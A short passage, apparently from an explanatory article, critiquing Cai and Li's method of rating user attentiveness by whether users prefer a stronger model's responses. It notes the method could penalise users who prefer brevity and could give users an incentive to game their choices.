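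Real users may have good reasons to prefer the weaker model's responses, such as brevity. The method would treat these users as careless and discard their views. If the stronger model usually writes more, the method would also count someone who always picks the longer response as attentive. Cai and Li suggest that companies could eventually reward attentive users with credits or badges. Users would then have a reason to guess which response came from the stronger model and choose it, even if they preferred the other.
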